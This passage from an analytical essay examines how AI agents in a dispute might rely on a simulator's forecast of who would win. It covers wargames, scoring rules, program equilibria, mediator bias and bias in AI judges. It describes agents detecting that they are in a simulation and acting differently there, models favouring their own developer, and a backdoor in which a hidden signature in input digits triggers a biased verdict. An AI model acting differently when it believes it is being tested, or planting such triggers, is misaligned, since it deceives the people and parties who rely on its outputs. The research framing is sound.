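In 2022 many experts were wrong about how the fighting in Ukraine would go. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* quotes a November 2021 forecast that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours", but they never took the city. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* criticises leading experts for their certainty as well as for misjudging both armies. A forecaster who had given Ukraine a 30% chance of holding Kyiv would have been much less wrong than one who gave it no chance, and a simulator needs to distinguish unlikely outcomes from impossible ones.

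### What wargames can show

In the two weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Marine Corps University ran a four-day wargame of the invasion's opening days. *The Wargame Before the War*, written by the organiser and players for War on the Rocks, says the real situation soon looked very like their game, apart from two major differences. A later article from the Modern War Institute credits the game with predicting almost all of Russia's major combat movements in the first week. This is the participants' own assessment, and it covers where the armies went more than who would win, but it shows that a wargame can sometimes forecast well.

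Professional wargamers tend to say that games are for exploring decisions, not forecasting. A game's result depends on the choices of a few players, and different players might choose differently. The designers also decide beforehand how strong each force is, so a game that assumes a capable Russian army cannot show that the real one is weaker. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) describes a mid-2022 meeting where RAND researchers who had spent years on games about a Russian attack on NATO reconsidered them in light of the war.

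There is also a simple statistical reason. If A would win 60% of the time, B still wins four games in ten, so one game says very little about the odds. Estimating a probability near 0.6 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92 games.

At four days each, 92 games would take about a year of continuous play. All of them would share any mistakes the designers had made about the two forces.

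### Wargames played by language models

Language models can play many more games than people can. In 2023, the WarAgent project used them to play the countries in several historical conflicts, including both world wars. A 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, which makes them doubtful substitutes for human players.

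In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The results below leave out the games in which a model played itself.

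| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one, so anyone predicting the second set from the first would have been wrong every time. Six games is a small sample, and Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to rely on a record from a single setting to predict results in another.

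The models' forecasts of each other's moves were often good on average. Possible moves were placed on a scale that went up to 1,000, for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The largest errors came at the most important moments. On the last turn of one game with a deadline, for example, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to stick to conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war.

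None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when losing. Agents like these might also refuse to hand over what a verdict assigned to their rival, although the game did not include any agreed way to settle.

Payne measured how language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. The rules of the game determined the consequences of their actions, so the results do not show who would win a real confrontation. In a dispute between AI agents, however, the agents' behaviour is a large part of what a simulator would have to predict. It would also have to predict what happens when the agents use their weapons or software against each other, and games of this kind use assumed results for that instead of predicting them.

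Whether a crisis will turn into a conflict is a separate question. An analysis from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, estimates that this happens about 70% of the time when one side sees the stakes as existential and about 37% of the time in less serious crises. A and B might use those figures to judge how urgently they need a settlement, but not to decide how to divide the stake.

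### Testing a simulator before relying on it

Before A and B agree to use a simulator, they can ask for evidence that its probabilities are right. It should at least be well calibrated, meaning that when it gives one side a 60% chance, that side should win about 60% of the time. But a simulator can be well calibrated and still useless, as it will be if it always gives the side listed first a 50% chance and the order of listing is random.

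A scoring rule can test for both accuracy and usefulness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Russia did not take Kyiv, so a forecaster who gave it a 95% chance of doing so would score 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and one who gave it 60% would score 0.36. A simulator that cannot average below 0.25 over many fights is no better than a forecaster who always says 50%, which scores 0.25 every time.

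The Brier score is also proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real estimate. If its real estimate is q and it reports r, its expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when r equals q. Counting correct winners does not have this property. A simulator that says 51% and one that says 99% get equal credit for naming the same winner, but they would divide the stake very differently.

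Back-testing applies these scores to past fights. A and B fix the simulator in advance, give it only the information people had before each fight, and compare its predictions with what happened. For the Gulf War, this means entering the prewar estimate of 480,000 Iraqi troops. Entering the corrected figure would test only the equations, but A and B will also rely on the inputs. A language model is especially hard to back-test because its training data probably includes how the wars ended.

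Checking a model's accuracy also takes many cases. By the same calculation as for wargames, checking that verdicts near 0.6 are right to within 0.1 takes about 92 fights with such verdicts. The largest test of Dupuy's model covered 76 battles of all kinds. If the two sides' losses from fighting allowed an error of only 0.02, the check would take about 2,300 fights with verdicts near 0.6.

A model that predicted past conflicts well may also be a poor guide to a new kind of fight. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) criticises the usual machine learning practice of testing a model on a held-back part of a dataset. It proposes judging a model by how much harm its errors could do across the range of situations it might face. A and B can do a simple version of this by varying the simulation's inputs across the range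 over which they honestly disagree. If the predicted outcome changes by more than their expected losses from fighting allow, they should not settle on it.

### Why fights between AI agents are harder to predict

No two powerful AI agents have fought a war, so a simulator of such a war can't be tested directly against past cases. Records of human wars are only loosely relevant, and cyber conflict, the closest comparison, has surprised people. Before 2022, many assumed that Russia's cyber and electronic warfare could help shape the war in Ukraine in its favour. The Strategy Bridge's *Hype or Hoax* argues that this assumption made Russian leaders complacent.

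Developers can make up for some of this by staging contests. Unlike armies, software can be copied and run hundreds of times in a sealed environment, so 92 trials might take days instead of a year. The trials would show how particular versions of two agents perform under particular conditions. But developers may update an agent within months, and the old version's record might not hold for the new one. In Payne's games, the results between two models reversed completely when a deadline was added, even though neither model had changed.

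Unknown software flaws may be the hardest factor to predict. Suppose A wins with probability 0.9 if its systems have no serious flaw that B can find, and with probability 0.1 if they have one. If f is the probability of such a flaw, A's chance of winning is 0.9 − 0.8f. If A and B agree on f, they can settle on the resulting verdict even if f is only a guess. But if A puts f at 0.2 and B puts it at 0.6, A gives itself a 0.74 chance of winning and B gives itself 0.58. These add up to 1.32, above the limit of 1.2 in the running example, so no division would satisfy both. Neither side has a record that would prove the other wrong, and if B searched A's systems to find out, it would do much of the work of an attack.

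## Simulating an opponent that reacts to the simulation

A simulator has to predict both how strong each side is and how hard it would fight. If a side decides how hard to fight after seeing the forecast, the forecast and that decision depend on each other.

Suppose A wins with probability 0.4 if B makes full effort and 0.7 if B makes half effort. B makes full effort if the forecast gives A a chance above 0.5, and half effort otherwise. If the simulator returns 0.7, the forecast is wrong because B reacts by making full effort, which lowers A's real chance to 0.4. A forecast of 0.4 is also wrong, because B then makes half effort and A's real chance rises to 0.7.

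The only forecast that can stay correct is 0.5, where B is indifferent between full and half effort. If B then makes full effort two thirds of the time, A's chance is

2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.5.

A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if it is still correct after both sides have reacted to it.

B's reaction matters even if the two sides never fight, because each side compares its share with what it would get by rejecting the verdict and fighting. The table assumes that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10, regardless of B's effort.

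| Forecast for A | A's share | B's share | B's effort in a fight | A's war payoff | B's war payoff | Who would rather fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | full | 30 | 50 | B |
| 0.4 | 40 | 60 | half | 60 | 20 | A |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | full two thirds of the time | 40 | 40 | neither |

In the original running example, the forecast could be off by 0.1 in either direction and both agents would still accept it. Here there is no margin, because B would reject any forecast above 0.5 and A would reject any below it. A higher cost of fighting restores some margin. If a full-effort fight cost B 15, B would accept any forecast up to 0.55, even though A's real chance would be only 0.4.

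### Finding a forecast that stays correct

A self-consistent forecast always exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the real probability. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues derive this from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). B's rule does not meet this condition because B's effort jumps at a forecast of 0.5, so the example has a self-consistent forecast only if B randomises there. If B's chance of making full effort instead rose steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast went from 0.49 to 0.51, the self-consistent forecast would be about 0.503.

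Economists have studied the same problem in public forecasts. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a correct forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, by contrast, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence events. But it defines accuracy as passing a set of statistical tests, and a forecaster could pass them over many events and still be wrong about one particular fight.

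There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability is then

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be correct. A and B could be in the same position if other agents tended to join whichever side the simulator favoured. A's share would be 10, 60 or 90, and better information about the two sides' strength would not show which to choose. If the simulator kept revising its forecast to match the reaction, it would end at 0.1 after any first guess below 0.6, and at 0.9 after any first guess above it. A and B therefore need to agree in advance on how the simulator will choose.

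Rewarding the simulator for accuracy can make things worse. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours honest forecasts only when forecasts do not affect the result. Suppose a favourable forecast attracts allies, so that a forecast of p makes A's real chance of winning 0.2 + 0.6p. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 0.5, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 1 change A's real chance to 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, and both have an expected score of 0.2. A simulator trained to get the best score would therefore award the whole stake to one side, when the honest forecast would divide it equally.

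Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent. For forecasts with two possible outcomes, they can design scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close as they like to a self-consistent one, if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Agents could therefore use such a rule for a verdict on who would win, but not for one that also covered each side's losses, because that verdict has more than two possible outcomes.

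The simulator could instead make a separate forecast for each thing B might do, such as 0.4 if B makes full effort and 0.7 if it makes half effort. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies how to score such forecasts using both the action taken and the outcome. Publishing the two numbers would not make either wrong. But A and B would still have to agree on how much effort B would make, and B would have a reason to claim it would make full effort.

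### Programs that read each other

Two AI agents might be able to read the code that decides each other's actions. Researchers usually study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

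In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit programs that can read each other before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching and the pair is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain a wide range of results in other games. The main requirement is that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst to it. If fighting is the worst that A and B can do to each other, these results include every division in the bargaining range, so the theorem does not help them choose one.

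Comparing texts is fragile because, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, two programs would defect against each other if someone had written one of them slightly differently. A program can instead search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate only if it finds one. If the maximum is high enough, two copies of this program both find the proof and cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into a computer-checkable form. They also found that programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated more when they had more information about each other.

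It may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network, but another program can still run it to see what it does. The simplest program that does this cooperates if its opponent cooperates in a simulation. Two such programs never finish when they play each other, because A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on. An earlier proposal by Oesterheld fixes this by having each program cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise copy what its opponent does in the simulation. The chain then stops after 19 simulations on average. An opponent that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

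This fix does not work for three players if each program simulates both of the others. Each simulation then starts an average of 1.9 more, so the tenth round alone would contain more than 600 simulations. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits the depth of every branch. Their programs can then sustain any outcome in which every player does strictly better than the worst result the others could force on it. Simulation without shared random numbers cannot achieve everything that comparing the programs' texts can.

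Language models can already predict some programs' behaviour by reading them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, even with the programs' names and comments removed. This task is easier than predicting a program that is also trying to predict the model.

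Reading or running a program is useful only if that program controls what the agent does. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on AI conflict gives the example of two robots that each press a button to make their move. Even if a robot's program outputs "cooperate", the robot may not press the matching button.

### Paying to simulate the other side

Sometimes only one side can simulate the other, and doing so takes resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this case and assumes that the simulation shows exactly what the other player will do. The simulating player then makes its best response.

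In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Defecting is so profitable that Alice refuses the offer.

Now suppose that Alice can simulate the AI for $7,000. If she always did so, Bobble would always cooperate, but then Alice would be wasting her money. If she never did, Bobble would defect. The two can settle into an equilibrium in which both randomise:

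- Bobble defects 7% of the time. A simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever it catches a defection, so it is worth 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 to her, exactly what it costs.
- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. Defecting then earns Bobble 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.

Alice makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000, while both would make nothing if Alice refused. If simulation cost only $2,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would defect just 2% of the time. The original equilibrium, in which Alice refuses because she expects Bobble to defect, remains possible.

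Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off whenever it takes few enough resources and only a lack of trust in the simulated player prevents cooperation. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the player that uses it.

Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100, and one will protect its profits with a four-letter password. The other partner would not risk guessing, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to jail. But if it could simulate its partner choosing the password, it would learn the password and steal the money. The partner with the password foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

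In other games, the ability to simulate harms the side that has it. In the running example, B would rather accept 30 than fight. But if B knows that A will simulate it and then make its best response, B can adopt a program that fights unless it gets 50. A sees this in the simulation and gives B 50, because the 50 left for A is as much as A would expect from fighting. B then gets all of the 20 that the two sides save by not fighting. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which this kind of commitment makes the simulating player worse off even when simulation is free and optional. A could protect itself by committing in advance to reject such demands, but the model does not allow this.

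### When the other side can randomise

An agent can make some of its choices with a random number generator that nobody else can predict. A simulation would then show how likely the agent is to cooperate, but not what it will do this time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that such randomisation can remove the benefit of simulation.

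In their example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot then either cooperates, earning each of them $20,000, or steals the loan. She can simulate the robot for $2,000. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time, because lending to it is profitable on average. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more than, say, 83.5% of the time. Lending to that robot earns Alice only about $200 on average, less than the simulation costs, so she doesn't simulate. Bob would then do better with a robot that always steals, so Alice refuses to lend.

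Letting Alice trust Bob partially can solve this problem. Suppose she can choose a safer arrangement that earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and lets it steal only $25,000 if it doesn't. To persuade her to choose the full loan, Bob's robot must now cooperate about 88% of the time. Lending to it earns Alice nearly $6,000 on average, which more than covers the cost of the simulation. Bob still occasionally submits a robot that always steals, which gives Alice a reason to check, but both of them make a profit. A and B might similarly benefit from an option between full settlement and war, such as settling part of the dispute first.

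Unpredictable choices can also make simulation safer. In the business example, a randomly generated password would protect the partner's money, because the simulation would not reveal the password. But there is probably no simple rule for when simulation helps. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether it helps is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do this quickly for every game.

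Randomness is less of a problem for predicting a fight, because a verdict is usually a probability. It matters more if A simulates B to check that B will honour the settlement, because B could submit an agent that honours it just often enough to make accepting worthwhile for A.

### Simulations inside simulations

A and B could also watch a simulation of themselves together before acting. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) finds that a single simulation would not get two agents to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The real agents know they are real because they have just watched a simulation, and neither can now change how the other acts, so both defect whatever they saw.

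The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and the agents in that simulation watch another. To stop this going on forever, the device refuses each request for a further simulation with a probability of, say, 1%. All the agents care only about what happens in reality, but none of them can tell whether they are real or simulated.

Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection, then defect. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. With the payoffs above, defecting gains it 2 if it is real. If it is in a simulation, the agents watching will defect too, and so will everyone above them, which lowers its real payoff from 3 to 1. On average, defecting therefore gains it 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and loses it 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Cooperation is stable here as long as the device runs each requested simulation at least half the time.

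Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and reality to the last. Like other repeated games, the arrangement can sustain unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. For example, one agent could threaten to defect unless the other let itself be exploited at every level where the number of simulations below was divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if everyone expects to gain from it, which would rule out outcomes worse than the usual one.

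A fixed limit on the number of simulations can prevent cooperation. If the device always runs exactly three, agents that have seen three know they are real, and defect. The agents one level down can predict this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

Nested simulations might help with commitment problems. In the earlier case, A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first and 0.5 by defending. Under an equal division, A gets 50 by keeping the peace and expects 65 from a surprise attack. Suppose B would attack first if it saw A attack in a simulation, leaving A with 40. A then gains 15 from attacking if it is not in a simulation and loses 10 if it is, so it keeps the peace if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is at least 60%.

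### Acting tougher inside the simulation

All of this depends on agents being unable to tell a simulation from reality. An agent that knows it is in a simulation can fight as hard as it likes, since it loses nothing real. Suppose B would make only half effort in a real fight, so A would win with probability 0.7. If B recognises the simulation and makes full effort, the verdict gives A only a 0.4 chance of winning, and B's share rises from 30 to 60. Unlike a false report of strength, this distorts the verdict even if every input is true. If A realises what has happened, it could go to war, because it would expect 60 from fighting and has been offered only 40.

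AI models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models studied could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance.

A and B could check for this by running several simulations that differ only in how obviously artificial they are. If B fights harder in the more obvious ones, its behaviour in those is a poor guide to how it would really fight. But if B behaves the same in all of them, it may have recognised every one as a simulation.

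The problem is easier to avoid with simple programs. Kovarik and colleagues describe two people who each send a program to a trusted third party to decide how much to donate to a charity. The programs receive only a list of numbers from earlier simulations, so they cannot tell which run will decide the real donations. Hiding the difference is much harder if the agents have to make the payments from online bank accounts, because the third party would need convincing copies of the banks' systems. A simulated war between AI agents would need convincing copies of everything the agents could inspect, including the systems they might attack.

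## Choosing a simulator both sides trust

An accurate simulator is useless to A and B unless both believe that it is accurate and fair. Before agreeing to divide the stake by its verdict, each side needs good reason to think that the simulator:

- predicts this kind of fight well enough for their margin of error
- has nothing to gain from either side's success
- will not pass one side's secrets to the other
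- runs the code they agreed on
- gives the other side no way to steer it, whether through its training, its inputs or the people who operate it.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that an agent can delegate a task without trusting whoever does it if the result is easy to check, like a mathematical proof. A forecast of a fight that never happens is very hard to check, because there is no outcome to compare it with. A and B therefore have to rely on evidence about the simulator itself, and the evidence they need depends on the kind of simulator they choose.

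| Simulator | Main weakness | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent third-party AI | its developer may favour one side or secretly control it | the developer has no ties to either side, and the AI has a public forecasting record |
| System the two sides build together | each side may try to plant something in it | both have time and similar technical skill |
| One model from each side, averaged | each side gains by skewing its own model | later events will show whose model was wrong |
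| Panel of models | the members may make the same mistakes | the members use very different methods |
| Forecasting market | a side can buy the price it wants | many outsiders are well informed, and many similar disputes end in fights |
| Human institution, such as a court | slow, may leak, and may know little about fights between AI agents | people control the stake and can wait |

### Averaging one model from each side

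Averaging gives each side a reason to distort its own model, though it looks fair because neither side has to accept the other's. Suppose both sides have good models that put A's chance of winning at 0.6. The average is 0.6 and A gets 60. If A alters its model to return 0.8, the average rises to 0.7 and A gets 70. B gains as much by altering its model in the other direction. If both keep going, A's model ends up returning 1 and B's returning 0, and the average is 0.5 whatever the facts are. If A's real chance were 0.75, it would expect 65 from fighting and would reject an offer of 50.

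The median of two numbers is the same as their average, so using a median helps only if A and B add a third, neutral model. If their own models return 1 and 0 and the neutral model returns 0.6, the median is 0.6. A and B would have gotten the same result by using the neutral model alone.

A median is more useful than an average for a panel. Suppose five neutral models return 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.66, and A corrupts the lowest so that it returns 1. The average rises by 0.09, but the median by only 0.03.

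A and B could also penalize skewing by having each side pay the other 100 times its own model's Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts. If A adds d to its honest forecast, its share rises by 50d, but its expected payment rises by 100d². A therefore does best by adding 0.25, and B by subtracting 0.25. Their models then return 0.85 and 0.35, which average to the honest 0.6. The two distortions cancel as long as the penalties are equal and neither forecast reaches 0 or 1.

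However, if A and B settle, there is no fight to score the forecasts against. They could score the models on staged contests, but a side could then submit a model that is accurate on staged contests and skewed on the real dispute.

A forecasting market has a worse version of the same problem. Outsiders would trade contracts that pay out if A wins a fight, and the price would serve as the verdict. If everyone gets a refund when A and B settle, A can buy enough contracts to push the price from 0.6 to 0.7, take an extra 10 of the stake, and get its money back. Traders who know the price is too high can't profit by correcting it, because their trades are refunded too.

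### Agreeing on the model is also a bargain

Choosing a single model avoids the problems of averaging, but A and B then have to agree on its assumptions. These include a win-probability function, which gives A's chance of winning against each type of B, such as strong or weak. They also include a prior, which gives the probability of each type before anyone has specific evidence.

Suppose A would beat a weak B with probability 0.8 and a strong B with probability 0.4.

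| Prior chance that B is strong | Verdict for A |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 |

A will argue that a strong B is unlikely and B will argue the opposite, because 20 of the stake depends on the answer. In the version of the research agenda published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, Jesse Clifton asks how two sides could agree on such things "without generating a regress of bargaining problems". Any procedure for choosing the prior needs its own assumptions, and each side will prefer the assumptions that give it more.

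The regress can end. If the simulator can confirm that B is strong, it no longer needs a prior for B's type, and the two sides can disagree only about the win-probability function. They also don't have to agree completely. If A believes the first row of the table and B believes the last, A gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning and B gives itself 0.5. The total is 1.2, the limit under the tolerance rule, so both can still accept a 60–40 split. Any narrowing of the disagreement makes more deals possible.

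Perhaps the best answer is to agree on the model before either side knows which inputs would favour it. In the earlier case of A's 100 units against B's 80 better ones, A wins under Lanchester's square law and B wins under the linear law, so once they know the forces, each side will prefer the law under which it wins. If they had chosen a law before knowing who would have more units and who would have better ones, both would have had reason to want the more accurate law. However, each side can then build its forces to suit the model rather than to win fights. For example, if the square law overrates large numbers of poor units, a side might acquire them.

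A and B could also back-test the candidates on past fights and adopt the one that scores best. They may then argue about which fights to include, since A will want cases that involve strengths like its own. Drawing the cases at random from a large pool would limit this, but no such pool exists yet for fights between AI agents.

### Whether a mediator should be neutral

If A and B can't agree on a model, they can let a third party choose one or make the forecast itself. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a neutral mediator can be less believable than a biased one when the mediator has its own information about one side and has to persuade the other.

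In the earlier case, A does not know whether fighting would cost B 10 or 30, and the two costs are equally likely. B would accept a demand for 70 either way, but would fight over a demand for 90 if its cost is 10. The mediator has intelligence about B that is right 80% of the time.

If the intelligence points to a cost of 30, A's best demand is 90, which carries a 20% risk of a fight. A mediator that cares only about peace would tell A that the cost is 10, so that A demands 70 and there is no fight. Since the mediator would say this whatever it had learned, A has no reason to believe it.

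Now suppose that the mediator is partly on A's side. It values each unit that A gets at 0.2, and a fight harms it by 10. If its intelligence points to 30, telling the truth is worth

0.2 × (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60) − 0.2 × 10 = 14.8

to the mediator, while claiming that the cost is 10 is worth 0.2 × 70 = 14. It therefore tells the truth, and A can also believe it when it says that B's cost is low and advises restraint. If the mediator valued A's gains at only 0.1, it would lie. Kydd also finds an upper limit on useful bias, because a mediator that cares too much about the issue may push its favoured side to take risks that the side itself would avoid.

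Kydd compares two real cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and Argentina's leader did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and Russia warned Serbia's leader to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was known to favour Serbia, and Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Two cases can't establish much, and Kydd cites a critic who doubts that Russia was still on Serbia's side.

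The case for impartiality is stronger when the mediator has no information of its own. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) proves that an unbiased mediator who can only make recommendations can prevent as much fighting as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. The mediator must keep each side's reports confidential, which reduces the incentive to lie, and must be able to commit to walking away in some cases. Hörner and colleagues accept that some bias may help when a mediator has independent information. So neutrality suits a simulator that only processes what A and B report, while Kydd's argument applies to one that adds information A and B have to take on trust.

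The evidence from real conflicts is mixed. Kydd cites a study in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts, but *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber, 2012) argues that biased mediation is relatively ineffective. Beber also argues that the mediators most likely to succeed are unlikely to get involved, so simply comparing success rates is misleading. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds that mediators are ineffective at building trust between two sides if they are biased towards one side or care only about cooperation.

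Using several mediators may be better than looking for one with the right amount of bias. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, found that agreements in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 were more likely when each side had at least one mediator biased towards it. A and B could similarly each check the neutral verdict with a model they trust. If a model that leans towards A also puts A's chance at 0.6, A has good reason to believe the chance is no higher.

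### How impartial AI judges are

An AI simulator may favour the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own company's controversies compared with other companies'. The experiment found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The bias was too subtle to notice in ordinary use, so if B's developer made the simulator, A could not rule out bias by trying the simulator a few times.

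Models may also favour other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open-weight models and found that judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A bias of 6.7 points, the average, in a forecast of a fight would use up two thirds of the margin of error in the running example. However, judging written answers is a different task from forecasting a fight, so the size of the bias may differ.

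Shared training data can have a similar effect. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on data from the judge or a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had produced the data, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when the data came from a different series in the same family. A and B should therefore ask what a simulator was trained on as well as who made it.

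Some of the apparent favouritism is accurate judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model competing against a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own answers every time. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models rate sets of story elements that they and the others had chosen. When the sets were unlabelled, the judges' preference for their own disappeared once the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that gave two neighbouring scores more than 80% of the time. But sets labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 out of 7, while similar sets labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of which model had chosen them.

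This is a good reason to hide which side supplied which inputs, but doing so may be difficult, because a simple program was right about half the time when identifying which of the ten models had made a selection, compared with 10% for guessing. The two sides' descriptions of their forces would probably reveal even more.

A panel does not solve the problem if its members think alike. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The effective number of independent votes is

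k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. No number of similar judges could raise it above about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong. The whole panel did no better than its best member, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. A panel consisting of a language model, a combat equation and a group of human experts might therefore be worth more than nine language models.

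### Hidden backdoors and building the simulator together

A developer can also give a model a bias that appears only on command. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed how to do this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose A secretly adds such a check to the simulator. The simulator gives unbiased verdicts in every test that B runs. In the real dispute, A declares 200,013 processors instead of 200,000 and makes similar small changes to its other inputs, so that the final digits contain a valid signature. The simulator detects the signature and raises A's chance of winning by 0.2.

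If standard cryptography is secure, nobody without the key can find such a backdoor by running the model. For some kinds of model, even reading all the weights (the numbers set during training) does not help. This is a serious objection to using an independent AI as the simulator, because A and B would have to trust its developer completely.

Building the simulator together closes some of the ways in:

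1. A and B agree on the training code, the design of the model and a source of data. They draw the training examples from that source at random, so that neither side picks them.
2. They generate the random numbers for training jointly. Each side chooses a secret number and publishes a code that commits it to that number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers and use the sum, which neither could have controlled.
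3. Each side trains the model on its own machines, and they compare the weights. If the training is exactly repeatable, any difference shows that someone departed from the procedure.

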